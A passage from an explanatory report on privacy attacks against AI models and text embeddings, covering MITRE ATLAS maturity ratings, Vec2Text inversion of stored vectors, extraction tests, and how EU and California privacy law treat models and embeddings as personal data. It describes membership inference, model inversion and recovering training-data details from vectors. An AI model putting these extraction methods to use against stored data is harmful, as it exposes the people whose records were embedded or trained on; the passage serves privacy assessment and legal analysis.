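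A rating can also cover a general category of attack without applying to every technique in it. MITRE gives each technique in *ATLAS* a maturity level. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. The general entry on stealing information through a model's interface is rated "realized", but only one of the three techniques under it, copying the model itself, has that rating. The other two, membership inference and model inversion, are rated "feasible". Someone who saw only the general entry might conclude that attackers are known to have inverted models to recover training data.

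A failed attack shows only that one method, with one budget, didn't recover one set of records. A thief who copied noise-protected vectors in 2023, when Vec2Text did badly against them, could run the newer denoising attack on that copy today.

A short record of the test is more useful than a score alone, because another team can use it to repeat the test or see that it no longer applies. For embedded notes, the record might read: "Vec2Text, 50 rounds, beam width 8; inverter trained on notes of 8 to 20 tokens; name and another detail correct in 12 of 300 notes; tested November 2026." If managers need a single number to set priorities, the record should accompany it.

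### Whether vectors and weights are personal data

The results of these tests can also affect which laws apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. If a model's weights count as such information, anyone who runs the model may have legal duties to the people in its training data, including answering their requests to access or delete their data.

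Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the statistical relations between them. On this view, holding a model is not the same as holding the data, though a company would still be responsible for what the model outputs.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a less general position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators decide case by case, considering all the means that the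 company or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. The Board says companies can test and document, among other things, a model's resistance to membership inference, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction.

Under this approach, the legal status of a model depends partly on experiments like the one with planted addresses. The device company's spring model, which reproduced seven of them, would have trouble qualifying as anonymous. The company would have better evidence for a retrained model that reproduced none, but the Board's standard covers anything an attacker is reasonably likely to try, not just the prompts in the company's test. In guidance that followed in July 2025, France's regulator, CNIL, said it expects developers to analyse whether people's data can be extracted from their models, normally by attacking the models.

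Opinion 28/2024 is about models and does not settle the status of embeddings in a database. There seems to be no European court ruling on text embeddings. The nearest ruling is probably *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. An EU banking authority had sent a consultancy comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data may be personal for the organisation that can connect the codes to names but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

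Under this reasoning, whether vectors are personal data would depend on who holds them. The device company can look up the email behind each vector, so for the company the vectors are almost certainly personal data. The provider of a hosted database that receives only the vectors would have to invert them to identify anyone. If the provider can query the embedding model, and the records are short notes with names in them, it has an easy and well-documented way to do so. If the chunks are long and the embedding model is private, it would have a stronger argument that it holds no personal data. Access to the embedding model and the length and content of the records would therefore affect the legal status of the vectors as well as the security rating.

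Some companies delete the original text and keep only the embeddings, believing that they no longer hold personal data. Elaasar and Lopes point out that an organisation that does this to meet a data-minimisation policy may still be keeping recoverable text.

The definition of personal data has been disputed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information isn't personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. In February 2026, the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, arguing that it would narrow the definition.

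Since January 2025, California's consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output it. A fine-tuned model that can produce Ruth's address fits that description well. The law is less clear about a vector store that holds no text, since nobody can read her address from it without an inverter.
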